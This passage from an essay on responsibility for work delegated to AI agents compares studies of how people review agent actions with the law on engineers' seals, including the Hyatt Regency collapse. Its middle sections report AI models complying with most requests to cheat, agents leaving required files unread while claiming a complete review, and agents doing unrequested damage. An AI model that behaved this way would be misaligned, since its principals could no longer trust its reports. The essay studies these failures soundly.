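Anscombe's account makes it harder for the dial-turner to disown the false reports. In this game, false reports are the only way to earn more than an honest player would. If she knows that and asks for maximum profit, the false reports are her means of getting it, and people intend their means as well as their ends. Anscombe thought it absurd that someone could avoid intending the means by telling herself that she was aiming only at the result. By contrast, keeping patients' symptoms for ever doesn't help anyone book an appointment, so the clinic's manager can want the page without wanting the storage.

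Most people instruct AI agents in words rather than with a dial, and words produced less cheating. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die game, about 25% asked for some dishonesty by their own account, or 40% according to independent raters. That is more than when people reported for themselves, but far less than with the dial. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents, but the human agents often refused to cheat outright, though refusing lost them money. Three of the four AI models that Köbis and colleagues tried complied with 98% of such requests, and the fourth with 79%. A principal who hints at something shady may therefore be less likely to meet an objection from these models than from a human assistant.

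The experiments involved a few cents and models that are now old. They show how people behave when they can give vague instructions, which doesn't settle what those people endorse. The results still pose a difficulty for the acceptance view, because the person who set the dial to profit never saw a false report, let alone approved one. A defender of the view can say that she accepted all the lies at once, because she knew there was no other way to make the money.

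That reply works for a die, but it is less convincing if the clinic manager tells her agent to "keep the appointment book full". The agent could do this honestly, such as by sending reminders, or less honestly, such as by hiding the button that cancels an appointment. She may not know which kind of method it will use, and may prefer not to ask. On the acceptance view, she then has the same reason not to look as the programmer who stopped opening her agent's files. On the authority view, she is responsible for the hidden button from the day the page goes live.

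## How much a principal learns by reviewing the work

Of the three views, only the acceptance view makes what the clinic manager endorses depend on whether she looks at the booking page. Its defenders therefore have the most reason to care how much people learn from reviewing an agent's work.

### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone doesn't show this, because if 97% of commands are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully will also approve 97%.

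Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it, whereas an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers stopped the command when it came early in a session, but about 5% did so after fifty or more prompts.

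Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check, and published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered fifty prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Responding to one planted command is also only part of a review. A programmer who approves a command carelessly may still notice its effects when she reads the code, unless the command has deleted something she needed.

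Even with all these allowances, 13.6% is very low for a command that was meant to look dangerous. There is also some evidence from real work. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are not typical, but in these a person could have refused the agent's actions.

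Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. About half of those who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 62% of users have switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A user who clicks "don't ask again" approves a type of action before seeing most of the actions it will cover.

Careful code review seems to be a poor guide to how closely a developer watches what an agent does. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both habits. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with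 agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible.

Some people reserve manual review for the actions that could do the most damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes how Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, normally leaves approvals to the automated check but verifies each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says, which is close to the authority view.

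### Why plans may get a closer look

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, thirteen times the rate for single actions. One likely reason is that a plan describes, mostly in ordinary language, what the agent will make, and the principal is the best judge of whether she wants it, while to judge a command she has to work out what it will do to her computer. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also seemed to pay most attention to whether the agent had understood them. When asked why they interrupted an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky command.

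Plans are also rarer than permission prompts, so people have less chance to get used to approving them. They can reject a plan without throwing away finished work.

Other explanations make the 39% less impressive. People often ask for a plan because the job is unclear, so a plan may be wrong more often than a command is dangerous. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to revise it. The user may mean "yes, but use the other library", which is closer to editing than to catching a mistake.

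An experiment could test whether people read plans more closely than command prompts by planting the same mistake in each. Half the participants would see a plan with a line about deleting the old customer table. The other half would see the plan without that line and later be asked to approve the command that deletes the table. If the first group caught the mistake more often, people probably read plans more closely. The experimenters could then give some participants a single plan and others fifty in a row. If those who got fifty ended up approving nearly everything, plans would have an advantage mostly because they are rare.

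Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show old and new code side by side or line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action. They propose testing whether people make better decisions when a prompt previews what an action will change. Showing people "this will delete 40,000 customer records" might lead to more refusals than showing them only the command. If so, people approve dangerous commands partly because they can't see what the commands will do.

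### Reading the finished code

Open-source projects keep public records of code reviews. A programmer or an agent submits a set of changes as a pull request, and others can comment on it before the project accepts it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and most of the rest had reviews only from other AI agents. People left a recorded review on about 16%, though other people may have read the code without commenting.

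People don't comment much on each other's code either. A study described in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether a person or an agent had written it, though people intervened in a smaller share of the agents' pull requests. When people do review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer reading or just more faults to fix. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such records give little insight into how individual reviewers judge the code.

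Half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested understanding directly with a randomised trial. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, and half were allowed a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others (InfoQ, 2026), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding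 and diagnosing errors, which is much of what a reviewer has to do.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who only had it write the code averaged 39%, while two who then asked follow-up questions about the code averaged 86%. A manager looking only at the submitted programs could hardly have told the two groups apart.

Six people are too few to settle anything, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that participants chose their own way of working, so the two who asked questions might have done well anyway. The same paper cites a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised their scores when they later worked without it, mostly among those who had asked it to explain concepts. Reviewing can therefore teach a principal a good deal, at least if she asks questions as she goes.

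The quiz tested the developers on the library in general, not on the code they had submitted. The assistant was also not an agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because the user has even less to think through. Someone who knows as little about the library as the four delegators did could read every line of the code and still not understand much of it well enough to have a reason to refuse it.

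### Reading the report instead of the work

A principal who is short of time may read only the agent's summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A summary referred to about one action in eleven, and someone who read only the summary could recover about a fifth of the log. A good summary leaves a lot out, because most people don't want to hear about every file the agent opened. But summaries covered the same share of the log whether or not a person later had to correct something in the session, so a principal can't tell from the amount of detail whether she should look further.

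The summaries also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely the further the work departed from it. A principal who studied and approved the plan could reasonably be satisfied by a summary that seems to match it, even though the agent may have done something else.

Some reports are wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents jobs that required reading a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported fixing the set-up of a database, although its code discarded every instruction for building the database.

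An agent's reports of failure may be more trustworthy than its reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents. Nine of the agents' reports lacked support in the record, and in all nine the agent claimed that the job was finished. In another 21 reports, the agent admitted that the work had failed or was only partly done, and the record contradicted none of them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a principal with limited time should spend it checking the jobs that the agent calls complete.

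The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how human oversight could get worse as AI systems become more capable.

A principal who approves the work after reading only the summary is like an engineer who approves a fabricator's detailed shop drawings without reviewing them. On the acceptance view, the principal does not endorse the ten actions in every eleven that the summary leaves out, unless she learned about them in some other way.

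### Defending choices one did not make

Psychologists have found that people give reasons even for choices they never made. A principal who reads the work itself can usually give reasons for approving it, but those reasons may be weaker evidence than they seem that she knew what she was accepting.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice, but in three of these rounds he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed, participants detected no more than 26%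 of the swaps.

Their explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed and confident as those for the faces they had chosen. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got a similar result with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

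Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the experiment with AI-written text. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one, which is a common way of collecting data to train models. In 200 cases, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice in 91% of these cases. One person compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

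This is a problem for the test of acceptance suggested by *Artwork Completion*, under which a principal accepts a piece of code if she would leave it alone because of something she has noticed about it. The participant who defended the Lucifer answer cited something they had noticed about it, though they had rejected the same answer shortly before. If a programmer would find reasons to defend whatever the agent gave her, her reasons don't show that she would have refused anything worse.

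A defender of the acceptance view can reply that people notice more than they say. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computerised versions of the experiment with 64 people and afterwards asked them to pick out the swaps. Participants identified about 65% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Their pupils had also widened when the wrong picture appeared, which usually indicates surprise. Some had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, others because they thought the swap was part of the experiment. People were more likely to speak up when they felt sure of their original choice.

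The 65% comes mainly from the experiment with colour photographs, in which participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't mentioned. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to what Johansson and colleagues used, they identified only 20 of 68. Grassi and colleagues point out that unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so they can't tell from their experiment how many of the other 48 people had noticed at the time and forgotten. Still, somebody who notices a swap and says nothing has accepted it knowingly. A programmer might likewise notice an unexpected library and say nothing if she assumes she asked for it.

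The defender can also say that these experiments test whether people remember an earlier choice, whereas accepting a piece of work is a new decision. If a man looks at the wrong photograph, likes the dark hair and is happy to keep it, he has accepted that photograph, whichever one he pointed to first. Gover's second intention, the decision that a work is good enough, is also about the finished work. A programmer can also compare the code with her specification, but the participants could not check against a photograph they had already handed back.

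This reply seems right, provided that the programmer really might have refused. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and it is hard to believe that they would have refused a slightly worse one. People can also refuse for poor reasons. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when they had reached those outcomes through an incorrect action.

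### Approving one's own opinions

The evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the acceptance view may come from a study that didn't trick its participants. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write short paragraphs about political questions. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for each participant, based on their stated opinion, their notes or their own paragraph. They could edit it until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI paragraph to their own.

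About ten thousand other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI. They found the same writers more confident with AI and somewhat more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the writers had said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a second experiment with 669 new writers, warnings about such effects did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it.

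The people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) had also not noticed that the AI was influencing what they wrote. They felt in full control because they could always edit the final text. They had an easier review than most people who delegate work, as did the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues, who had a short text to check against their own opinions. A programmer reviewing two thousand changed lines usually has a harder task.

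By Anscombe's point about descriptions, a writer can accept a paragraph as a clear statement of her opinion without accepting it as one that makes her sound more extreme. She could hardly have learned from reading the paragraph that it makes her sound more extreme, since that depends on how thousands of strangers react on average. The writers who got a warning knew that their paragraph might have this effect, but not whether it did. A defender of the acceptance view can consistently say that the writer endorses the words and not the impression they leave, but a reader who took offence would probably expect her to answer for both.

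## Signing for others' technical work: the architect's and engineer's seal

An engineer in charge of a large building can't redo every calculation, just as a programmer can't read everything her AI agent changes, but she is still responsible for the drawings she seals. Licensing boards and courts have argued for decades about whether this is proper when other people did the work and she did not fully check it. They mostly agree that she is responsible, but agree much less about what she must do before signing.

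### Responsible control

Each US state licenses its own architects. The state boards belong to the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), which publishes a model law and model regulations for them to adopt or alter. Under the model rules, an architect may seal other people's work only if she had responsible control over it.

An older version of the *National Council of Architectural Registration Boards Rules of Conduct* defines responsible control as the amount of control over drawings and specifications, and detailed professional knowledge of their contents, that an architect working to the required standard of care ordinarily has during their preparation.

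Control is the power to decide what goes into the documents. Under the D.C. Municipal Regulations, an architect with control considers the alternatives for each technical decision and either makes it herself or approves it before anyone carries it out. She also judges whether the specialists are qualified and whether their advice applies. Someone who can only reject the finished drawings has much less control, similar to what the producer Geshwind had over his animator.

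Knowledge means knowing the contents well enough to judge them as a professional. Section 5535.1 of the California Business and Professions Code mentions only control, though an architect presumably has to know what is in the drawings to control their contents.

The words "during their preparation" add a condition about timing. Under the Iowa Architectural Examining Board's *Rules of conduct*, an architect who reviews documents after other people have prepared them, or even corrects them, has not exercised what Iowa calls "responsible charge", because she had neither control nor detailed knowledge while the others were working.

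The comparison with ordinary practice keeps the test realistic, because no competent architect checks every line of every drawing. The test can also change as practice changes. If careful architects came to rely on software for certain checks, an architect who did the same would probably still have responsible control.

In June 2022, NCARB adopted a new definition based on the architect's authority and on her knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate and integrate the design decisions. Mississippi's board thought these three verbs could mean almost anything. It proposed an optional footnote, set out in NCARB's *Resolutions to be Acted Upon* (2023), that would require the architect or her employee to deal directly with the client. The architect herself would have to be involved before the documents were complete and review the final version. "Mere review" of work by people she did not employ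 would not be enough.

NCARB's directors opposed the footnote 14–0. They objected that it would put two concepts of responsible control into one set of rules and that most states did not work this way. Mississippi, however, could name several states that had some or all of its criteria, including Missouri and Tennessee. The underlying disagreement was about whether an architect who delegates has to take part in the work or only has to be able to direct it.

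### Who may seal what

The same document contains NCARB's model regulation on seals. An architect may seal documents that she prepared herself or that others prepared under her responsible control. She may also seal another architect's work if she has reviewed it and has either coordinated its preparation or integrated it into her own. If she integrates it, she must keep records of the nature and extent of her review. A separate rule allows her to seal another architect's standard design for a prototypical building, such as a shop that a chain builds in many towns, but she must modify it to meet local requirements.

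Iowa has a similar exception for licensed consultants. The architect may seal a consultant's part of the documents if she has reviewed it and coordinated its preparation, and "intends to be responsible for its adequacy".

It makes sense to ask less of an architect when the person whose work she seals is also licensed, because someone qualified has already exercised judgement and a board can discipline that person too. An AI agent doesn't fit easily into the existing categories, since it is neither another architect nor an individual under her control. If it counts as a tool, she has arguably prepared whatever it produces, however little she did. If it is more like an unlicensed assistant, she needs responsible control while it works, and in Iowa reading the result afterwards would not give her that.

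### Shop drawings and delegated design

The structural engineer's drawings specify a building's frame, but a steel fabricator needs more detail to cut and drill the pieces. So the fabricator prepares shop drawings, which show each part and how it joins the next, and sends them back for approval before making anything.

This approval covers less than it seems to. Under the American Institute of Architects' standard conditions, an architect who reviews a contractor's submission is not approving safety precautions or construction methods, according to IRMI's *Design Professional Review of Submittals under the AIA Documents*. The contract determines what she does check. For the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, for example, the engineers agreed to check that the shop drawings conformed to the design concept and the information in the contract documents.

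An engineer may also leave part of the design to the fabricator. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes this practice for steel connections. A fabricator's staff can look up a simple connection in a manual without being engineers. A connection that takes unusual loads must be designed by an engineer, and so may one whose failure would bring down the whole structure. The structural engineer can have the fabricator design any of these connections, and shows this in how she draws them, but she remains responsible for whether they are strong enough.

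### One rod or two

The Hyatt Regency had an atrium with three walkways hanging from its roof. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. The structural engineering firm was G.C.E. International. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his seal on the structural drawings, and an employee, Daniel Duncan, ran the project day to day.

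The original drawings showed six long steel rods running from the roof down through both walkways. The steel box beams under each walkway rested on nuts and washers on the rods. The rods therefore carried each walkway's weight directly, and neither walkway held up the other.

In early 1979, according to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, the fabricator, Havens Steel Company, changed this design to simplify assembly. Six rods would now run from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway, and six more from the fourth-floor walkway to the second. The original arrangement was like two people each gripping the same rope. In the new one, only the upper person grips the rope, and the other hangs from her ankles. The upper person has to hold on twice as hard, though the rope bears the same weight.

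If P is the load that one walkway puts on one rod, the loads are as follows.

| Where the load acts | Single rods, as designed | Double rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Rod between the roof and the fourth floor | 2P | 2P |
| Connection under the fourth-floor walkway | P | 2P |
| Connection under the second-floor walkway | P | P |

The two walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds, or 71,000 each. Dividing 71,000 among six rods gives a P of about 11,800 pounds with the walkways empty, so the change raised the load on each fourth-floor connection to about 23,700 pounds. Both figures are slightly high because the ends of the walkways also rested on the building, but the ratio between them is right.

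The original design was also too weak. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) found that, with single rods, the connections would have had about 60% of the capacity that the city's building code required. Doubling the load halved that to about 30%, leaving the walkways barely able to carry their own weight from the day they went up. The Bureau calculated the actual figure as 31%, based on the load at the time of the collapse.

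### Why nobody designed the connection

Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the connections, but his final drawings showed what looked like a finished connection, and Havens took it for one. The drawings also left out some of the load information that Havens would have needed and that Duncan had included in his preliminary sketches. According to *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014), either side could have designed the connection, but neither did because the drawings were ambiguous.

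Another layer of delegation made this worse. Tara Hoke, the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, said in 2007 that Havens had a sudden increase in work and passed the shop drawings to an outside detailer. The detailer did no calculations, assuming that somebody had already designed the double-rod connection.

The engineers had several chances to notice the problem. In Gillum's account, as Hoke reports it, the fabricator asked for the change by telephone, and Duncan agreed on the understanding that a written request would follow, but none came. When one of the architects asked whether two rods would be safe, Duncan said yes without having done all the necessary calculations. The shop drawings then arrived with a request for quick approval. A G.C.E. technician compared the sizes and materials with the design drawings and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and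 the change from one to two. Duncan told him it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of such connections, but nobody made one. Duncan did not even sketch the assembled connection.

By the end, the shop drawings carried stamps showing that the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all reviewed them.

Duncan knew about the second set of rods and approved it, but he does not seem to have realised that he was also approving twice the load on the connection. Anscombe's point about descriptions applies here too. On the acceptance view, he endorsed the second set of rods but not the doubled load. That may accurately describe what he had in mind, but it is not an adequate answer to the people who had to walk under the connection.

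The last chance came during construction, when part of the hotel's atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The engineers wrote in their report that "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory", but they had checked only the roof steel. An AI agent does much the same thing when it claims to have done a complete review but hasn't read some of the files.

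The hotel opened in July 1980. On the evening of 17 July 1981, with some 1,500 to 2,000 people in the lobby, a fourth-floor connection gave way and both walkways fell. The court counted 114 dead and at least 186 injured, while the Bureau reported 113 dead. The Bureau estimated that about 63 people were on the walkways. It concluded that the original single rods, though they did not meet the code, would have held that evening.

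### The ruling in Duncan v. Missouri Board

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against both engineers and their firm in 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found them guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board then revoked their licences. The Court of Appeals upheld these decisions in 1988, except for one finding against Gillum that the complaint had not covered.

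In his defence, Gillum came close to saying that he had lacked responsible control. He testified that the people who prepared the shop drawings did not work for him, and that "without authority and ability to direct them" he could not accept responsibility for what they did. He and Duncan added that engineers customarily let fabricators design connections.

The court replied that custom could not override the statute. Under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any of the plans for a project takes responsibility for all of its engineering unless he expressly disclaims part of it. That included shop drawings that other people made after he had sealed his own, much as a programmer who approves her agent's plan may have to answer for code it has not yet written. The court called the duty non-delegable, meaning that an engineer remains responsible for work he hands to others. Gillum's firm had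 contracted to supply all the structural engineering, and the law did not require the fabricator's employees to have licences, so if Gillum did not answer for the connections, no licensed engineer would.

Gillum could have refused to approve the drawings until somebody had calculated whether the connection would hold. To do that, he didn't need the authority to direct Havens's staff, although it is easy to feel some sympathy for his point about lacking it.

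The commission found him grossly negligent because he sealed a structural drawing without either reviewing it or making sure that someone else had, not because he failed to do every calculation himself. An engineer can meet that standard even on a project far too big for one person to check. The commission also disciplined him for Duncan's failings, whether or not he had shared in them. A professional can therefore lose her licence through someone else's fault. The court justified this by saying that discipline is meant to protect the public rather than to punish.

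Gillum's professional society, the American Society of Civil Engineers, also held him responsible, but blamed him less than the state did. Hoke reports that the society's conduct committee recommended expelling him. The board instead decided that he was "vicariously responsible" but not guilty of gross negligence, and suspended him for three years.

The court was ruling on the engineers' licences, not on damages, and it pointed out that they would have deserved discipline even if the walkways had never fallen. *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*, from a guide to Missouri legal practice, describes litigants who have since tried to extend the ruling, citing it to argue that a seal on a set of drawings is enough by itself to make the engineer liable to them.

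### The engineer who checked but had not supervised

Twenty years later, the same Missouri board tried to discipline an engineer for almost the opposite conduct, as the Supreme Court of Missouri recounts in *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008). A builder had hired an architect, Allen McInnis, to design a warehouse and office in Independence. The city's planning commission wanted changes. McInnis made them, asked for another $17,000, and refused to seal the plans until he got it.

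The builder went to an engineer, Bruce Bird, instead. Bird reviewed McInnis's drawings, did structural calculations, worked out how storm water would drain, revised the roof structure and moved a doorway. Then he sealed every page. McInnis complained to the board. Although nobody claimed the plans were faulty, the board suspended Bird's licence for three years because he had sealed them without preparing them or supervising their preparation.

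The Supreme Court reversed the decision. The statute refers to documents that the engineer "prepared", and the court observed that this does not mean "drafted", since otherwise no engineer could reuse a standard detail from a textbook. Bird had prepared the plans by checking them, recalculating where necessary and changing what needed changing. By sealing them without separating his work from McInnis's, he had accepted responsibility for all of it, as the statute required. The court suspected that the complaint was really part of McInnis's fee dispute, and it noted that licensing exists to protect the public, not architects' income.

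Gillum was in charge from the start and did not make sure that anyone checked. Bird had no control while McInnis was drawing, but he checked the result. The Supreme Court drew this contrast, saying that the problem in the Hyatt case had been a failure to review, not a failure to supervise. That seems right to me, because an engineer who watches an architect design a warehouse does not make it safer if she never works out whether the roof will hold.

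Iowa's rule still has some merit. Someone who first sees a design when it is finished doesn't see the options the designer rejected, and may not think to question an assumption made at the start. An Iowa architect who did what Bird did would probably break the rule, because she would have reviewed and corrected the work only after someone else had prepared it.

The court's reading of "prepared" in Bird helps someone who takes over an AI agent's work, but its reasoning about supervision depended on McInnis's licence, and an AI agent has no licence. The court read the board's regulation as still forbidding an engineer to seal the work of an unlicensed subordinate whom she had not directly supervised.

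A rule that Missouri's board introduced in 2003, too late to apply to Bird, suggests how much checking a takeover would need. Under the rule, an engineer who takes over from one who is no longer available must perform all the professional services herself, including the calculations and building-code research, and compile a complete design file, but she doesn't have to redo the drafting. A principal who applied this standard to an agent's code would still have to do nearly all the thinking herself, even though the agent had done the typing.

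### What the professional bodies say about AI

NCARB adopted a statement on AI in 2024, which Building Enclosure reprints in *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*. At an earlier workshop, 150 members of licensing boards had disagreed about how far regulators should get involved, but came close to a consensus that boards should not limit useful technology or judge particular tools. But any new rule must keep the licensed architect in responsible control and accountable for everything under her seal. The statement describes AI as a tool and "not a replacement for professional judgement".

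NCARB also promised to reassess whether its definition of responsible control suits AI tools, but there is little sign yet of a result. The papers for the California Architects Board's *Board Meeting* (2026) in February list AI as a topic for a session with NCARB's chief executive. They also include NCARB's three draft resolutions for the year, which concern an agreement with Britain's regulator, a tidying-up of old policies and a route to certification for architects who took historic exams. The California Architects Board (2026) listed the same three in May, before NCARB's annual meeting in June. None was presented as dealing with AI or responsible control.

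The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada published its own statement on 28 April 2026 (RAIC, 2026). It says that AI does not replace an architect's duty of care, judgement or accountability for work done under her supervision. It goes further than NCARB on checking by asking architects to review and verify whatever AI produces before they rely on it. It also says they should be open about AI's part in professional work where it contributes meaningfully.

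American engineers have the most specific guidance. In 2025 NCEES, the national council of engineering and surveying boards, adopted a position statement that makes licensed professionals responsible for decisions based on AI output. Under the statement, they should make "independent checks" of the output and document the methods, data and assumptions behind the results, and they must not use AI to practise outside their own competence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors to its licensees, passes the statement on but notes that it is not law in Idaho.

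Bird's recalculations were independent in the sense that matters, because they could have shown that McInnis was wrong. The technician at G.C.E. checked the shop drawings against the design drawings, which were themselves deficient, so he could have found every size and material in order and still missed that the connection was too weak. A programmer who runs only the tests that her agent wrote has the same problem.

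None of these bodies says how much checking is enough. Under their statements, an engineer who uses an AI agent to design a hundred connections is responsible for all of them, but she still has to decide whether to recalculate all hundred, ten, or only those whose failure would cause a collapse. The Hyatt court offers some guidance, because it held that the care an engineer owes rises in proportion to the harm her design could do.

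### What a seal is worth

A seal gives a building's owner, and anyone hurt in the building, a named person who must explain the design and can't avoid responsibility by saying someone else did the work. This is very useful, particularly when many firms worked on the drawings and each could blame another. The Supreme Court of Missouri also described this personal liability as an extra incentive for engineers to guarantee their work.

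In Iowa, a seal is prima facie evidence that the named architect prepared the documents or had responsible charge of them, so a court will accept this unless someone proves otherwise. But a seal does not show that the architect looked at the documents. At the Hyatt, the paperwork recorded reviews by three firms, and none of them had caught the overloaded connection.

Sometimes a seal does not even show that the named person signed. The Kentucky Board of Architects (2026) reports that a building official received plans bearing a seal stolen from a licensed architect. Another complaint concerned e-mails in which unlicensed people offered architects "code-compliant plans for stamping and sealing". The senders evidently expected some architects to put their names to drawings they had no part in making. The board voted to send cease-and-desist letters and refer the matter to the state's attorney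 general.

A person can properly answer for work she has not fully checked if she has the authority to insist on checks and makes sure that somebody competent does the important ones. If neither is true, she still has to answer for the work, but she should not have signed it. Gillum was responsible for about ten engineers, each supervising six or seven projects at a time, and he admitted that he could not personally oversee every aspect of the design. If AI agents prepared the drawings, an engineer could take on far more than sixty or seventy projects, with no more time to check them.

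## Whether a principal can disown what her instructions produced

Jack Gillum told a court that he could not accept responsibility for shop drawings made by people he didn't direct, but he lost his licence. The American sculptor Donald Judd sold a collector the right to have sculptures made from his plans, then disliked the results and announced that they were not his. The museum that now owns them largely agrees with him.

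Judd and Gillum denied different things. Judd denied authorship of the sculptures, and Gillum denied having to answer for a connection that had failed. A principal can also deny having authorised something, as an employer does when she says her agent exceeded his instructions. She may be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, she may be right that a bad idea was someone else's but wrong that she doesn't have to answer for it.

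### What Judd sold

Judd designed plain boxes and walls in metal and plywood, which factories and carpenters made under his supervision. In the 1970s the Italian collector Giuseppe Panza bought some of these works before anyone had built them. Panza later told Judd that buying on paper made sense because Italy charged 24% in tax and customs duty on an imported artwork but nothing on an artist's project.

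Karol (2018), in *Permissive Certificates*, describes the certificate for one such work, a row of seven open-backed plywood boxes. It was a single page with a sketch, which named Panza as the owner and gave him the right to have the work built, provided that he notified Judd and acted "in strict and exact compliance" with the document. Other certificates went further, according to *Works On Paper*, a blog post about research in Panza's archive. They allowed the owner to make a temporary copy for an exhibition and destroy it afterwards, or to remake a work elsewhere to save transport costs, as long as he then destroyed the original.

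Judd complained that his dealer, Leo Castelli, and Castelli's lawyer had made the arrangements with Panza. *40,000 Words By Or About Donald Judd* (2025) reports that a lawyer signed Judd's name on one of the certificates. But Judd admitted that he had signed some papers himself, and he based his case on what he thought had been agreed. In a 1990 essay, reprinted in The Brooklyn Rail as *Una Stanza Per Panza* (2021), he maintained that the works were to be made only under his supervision and installed permanently. He had accepted a low price because of that promise.

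An ordinary certificate of authenticity confirms that an existing object is genuine. Karol reads Judd's certificates as also giving permission to make new objects, which makes them a kind of copyright licence, combined with a right to use Judd's name if the owner kept to the conditions. Nobody can certify in advance that an object will meet those conditions. Karol imagines someone reprinting a text work by Felix Gonzalez-Torres with "then" in place of "than" in the phrase "Somewhere better than this place". The certificate would still be genuine, but the misprinted sheets would not be the work, and somebody would have to look at them to find that out.

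On this reading, an owner who departs from the instructions in any way that matters loses the protection of the licence, and the artist could sue. Judd preferred not to sue, because he thought lawsuits were never about the substance of a dispute and that his time was worth more than his opponent's.

### What Panza built from the plans

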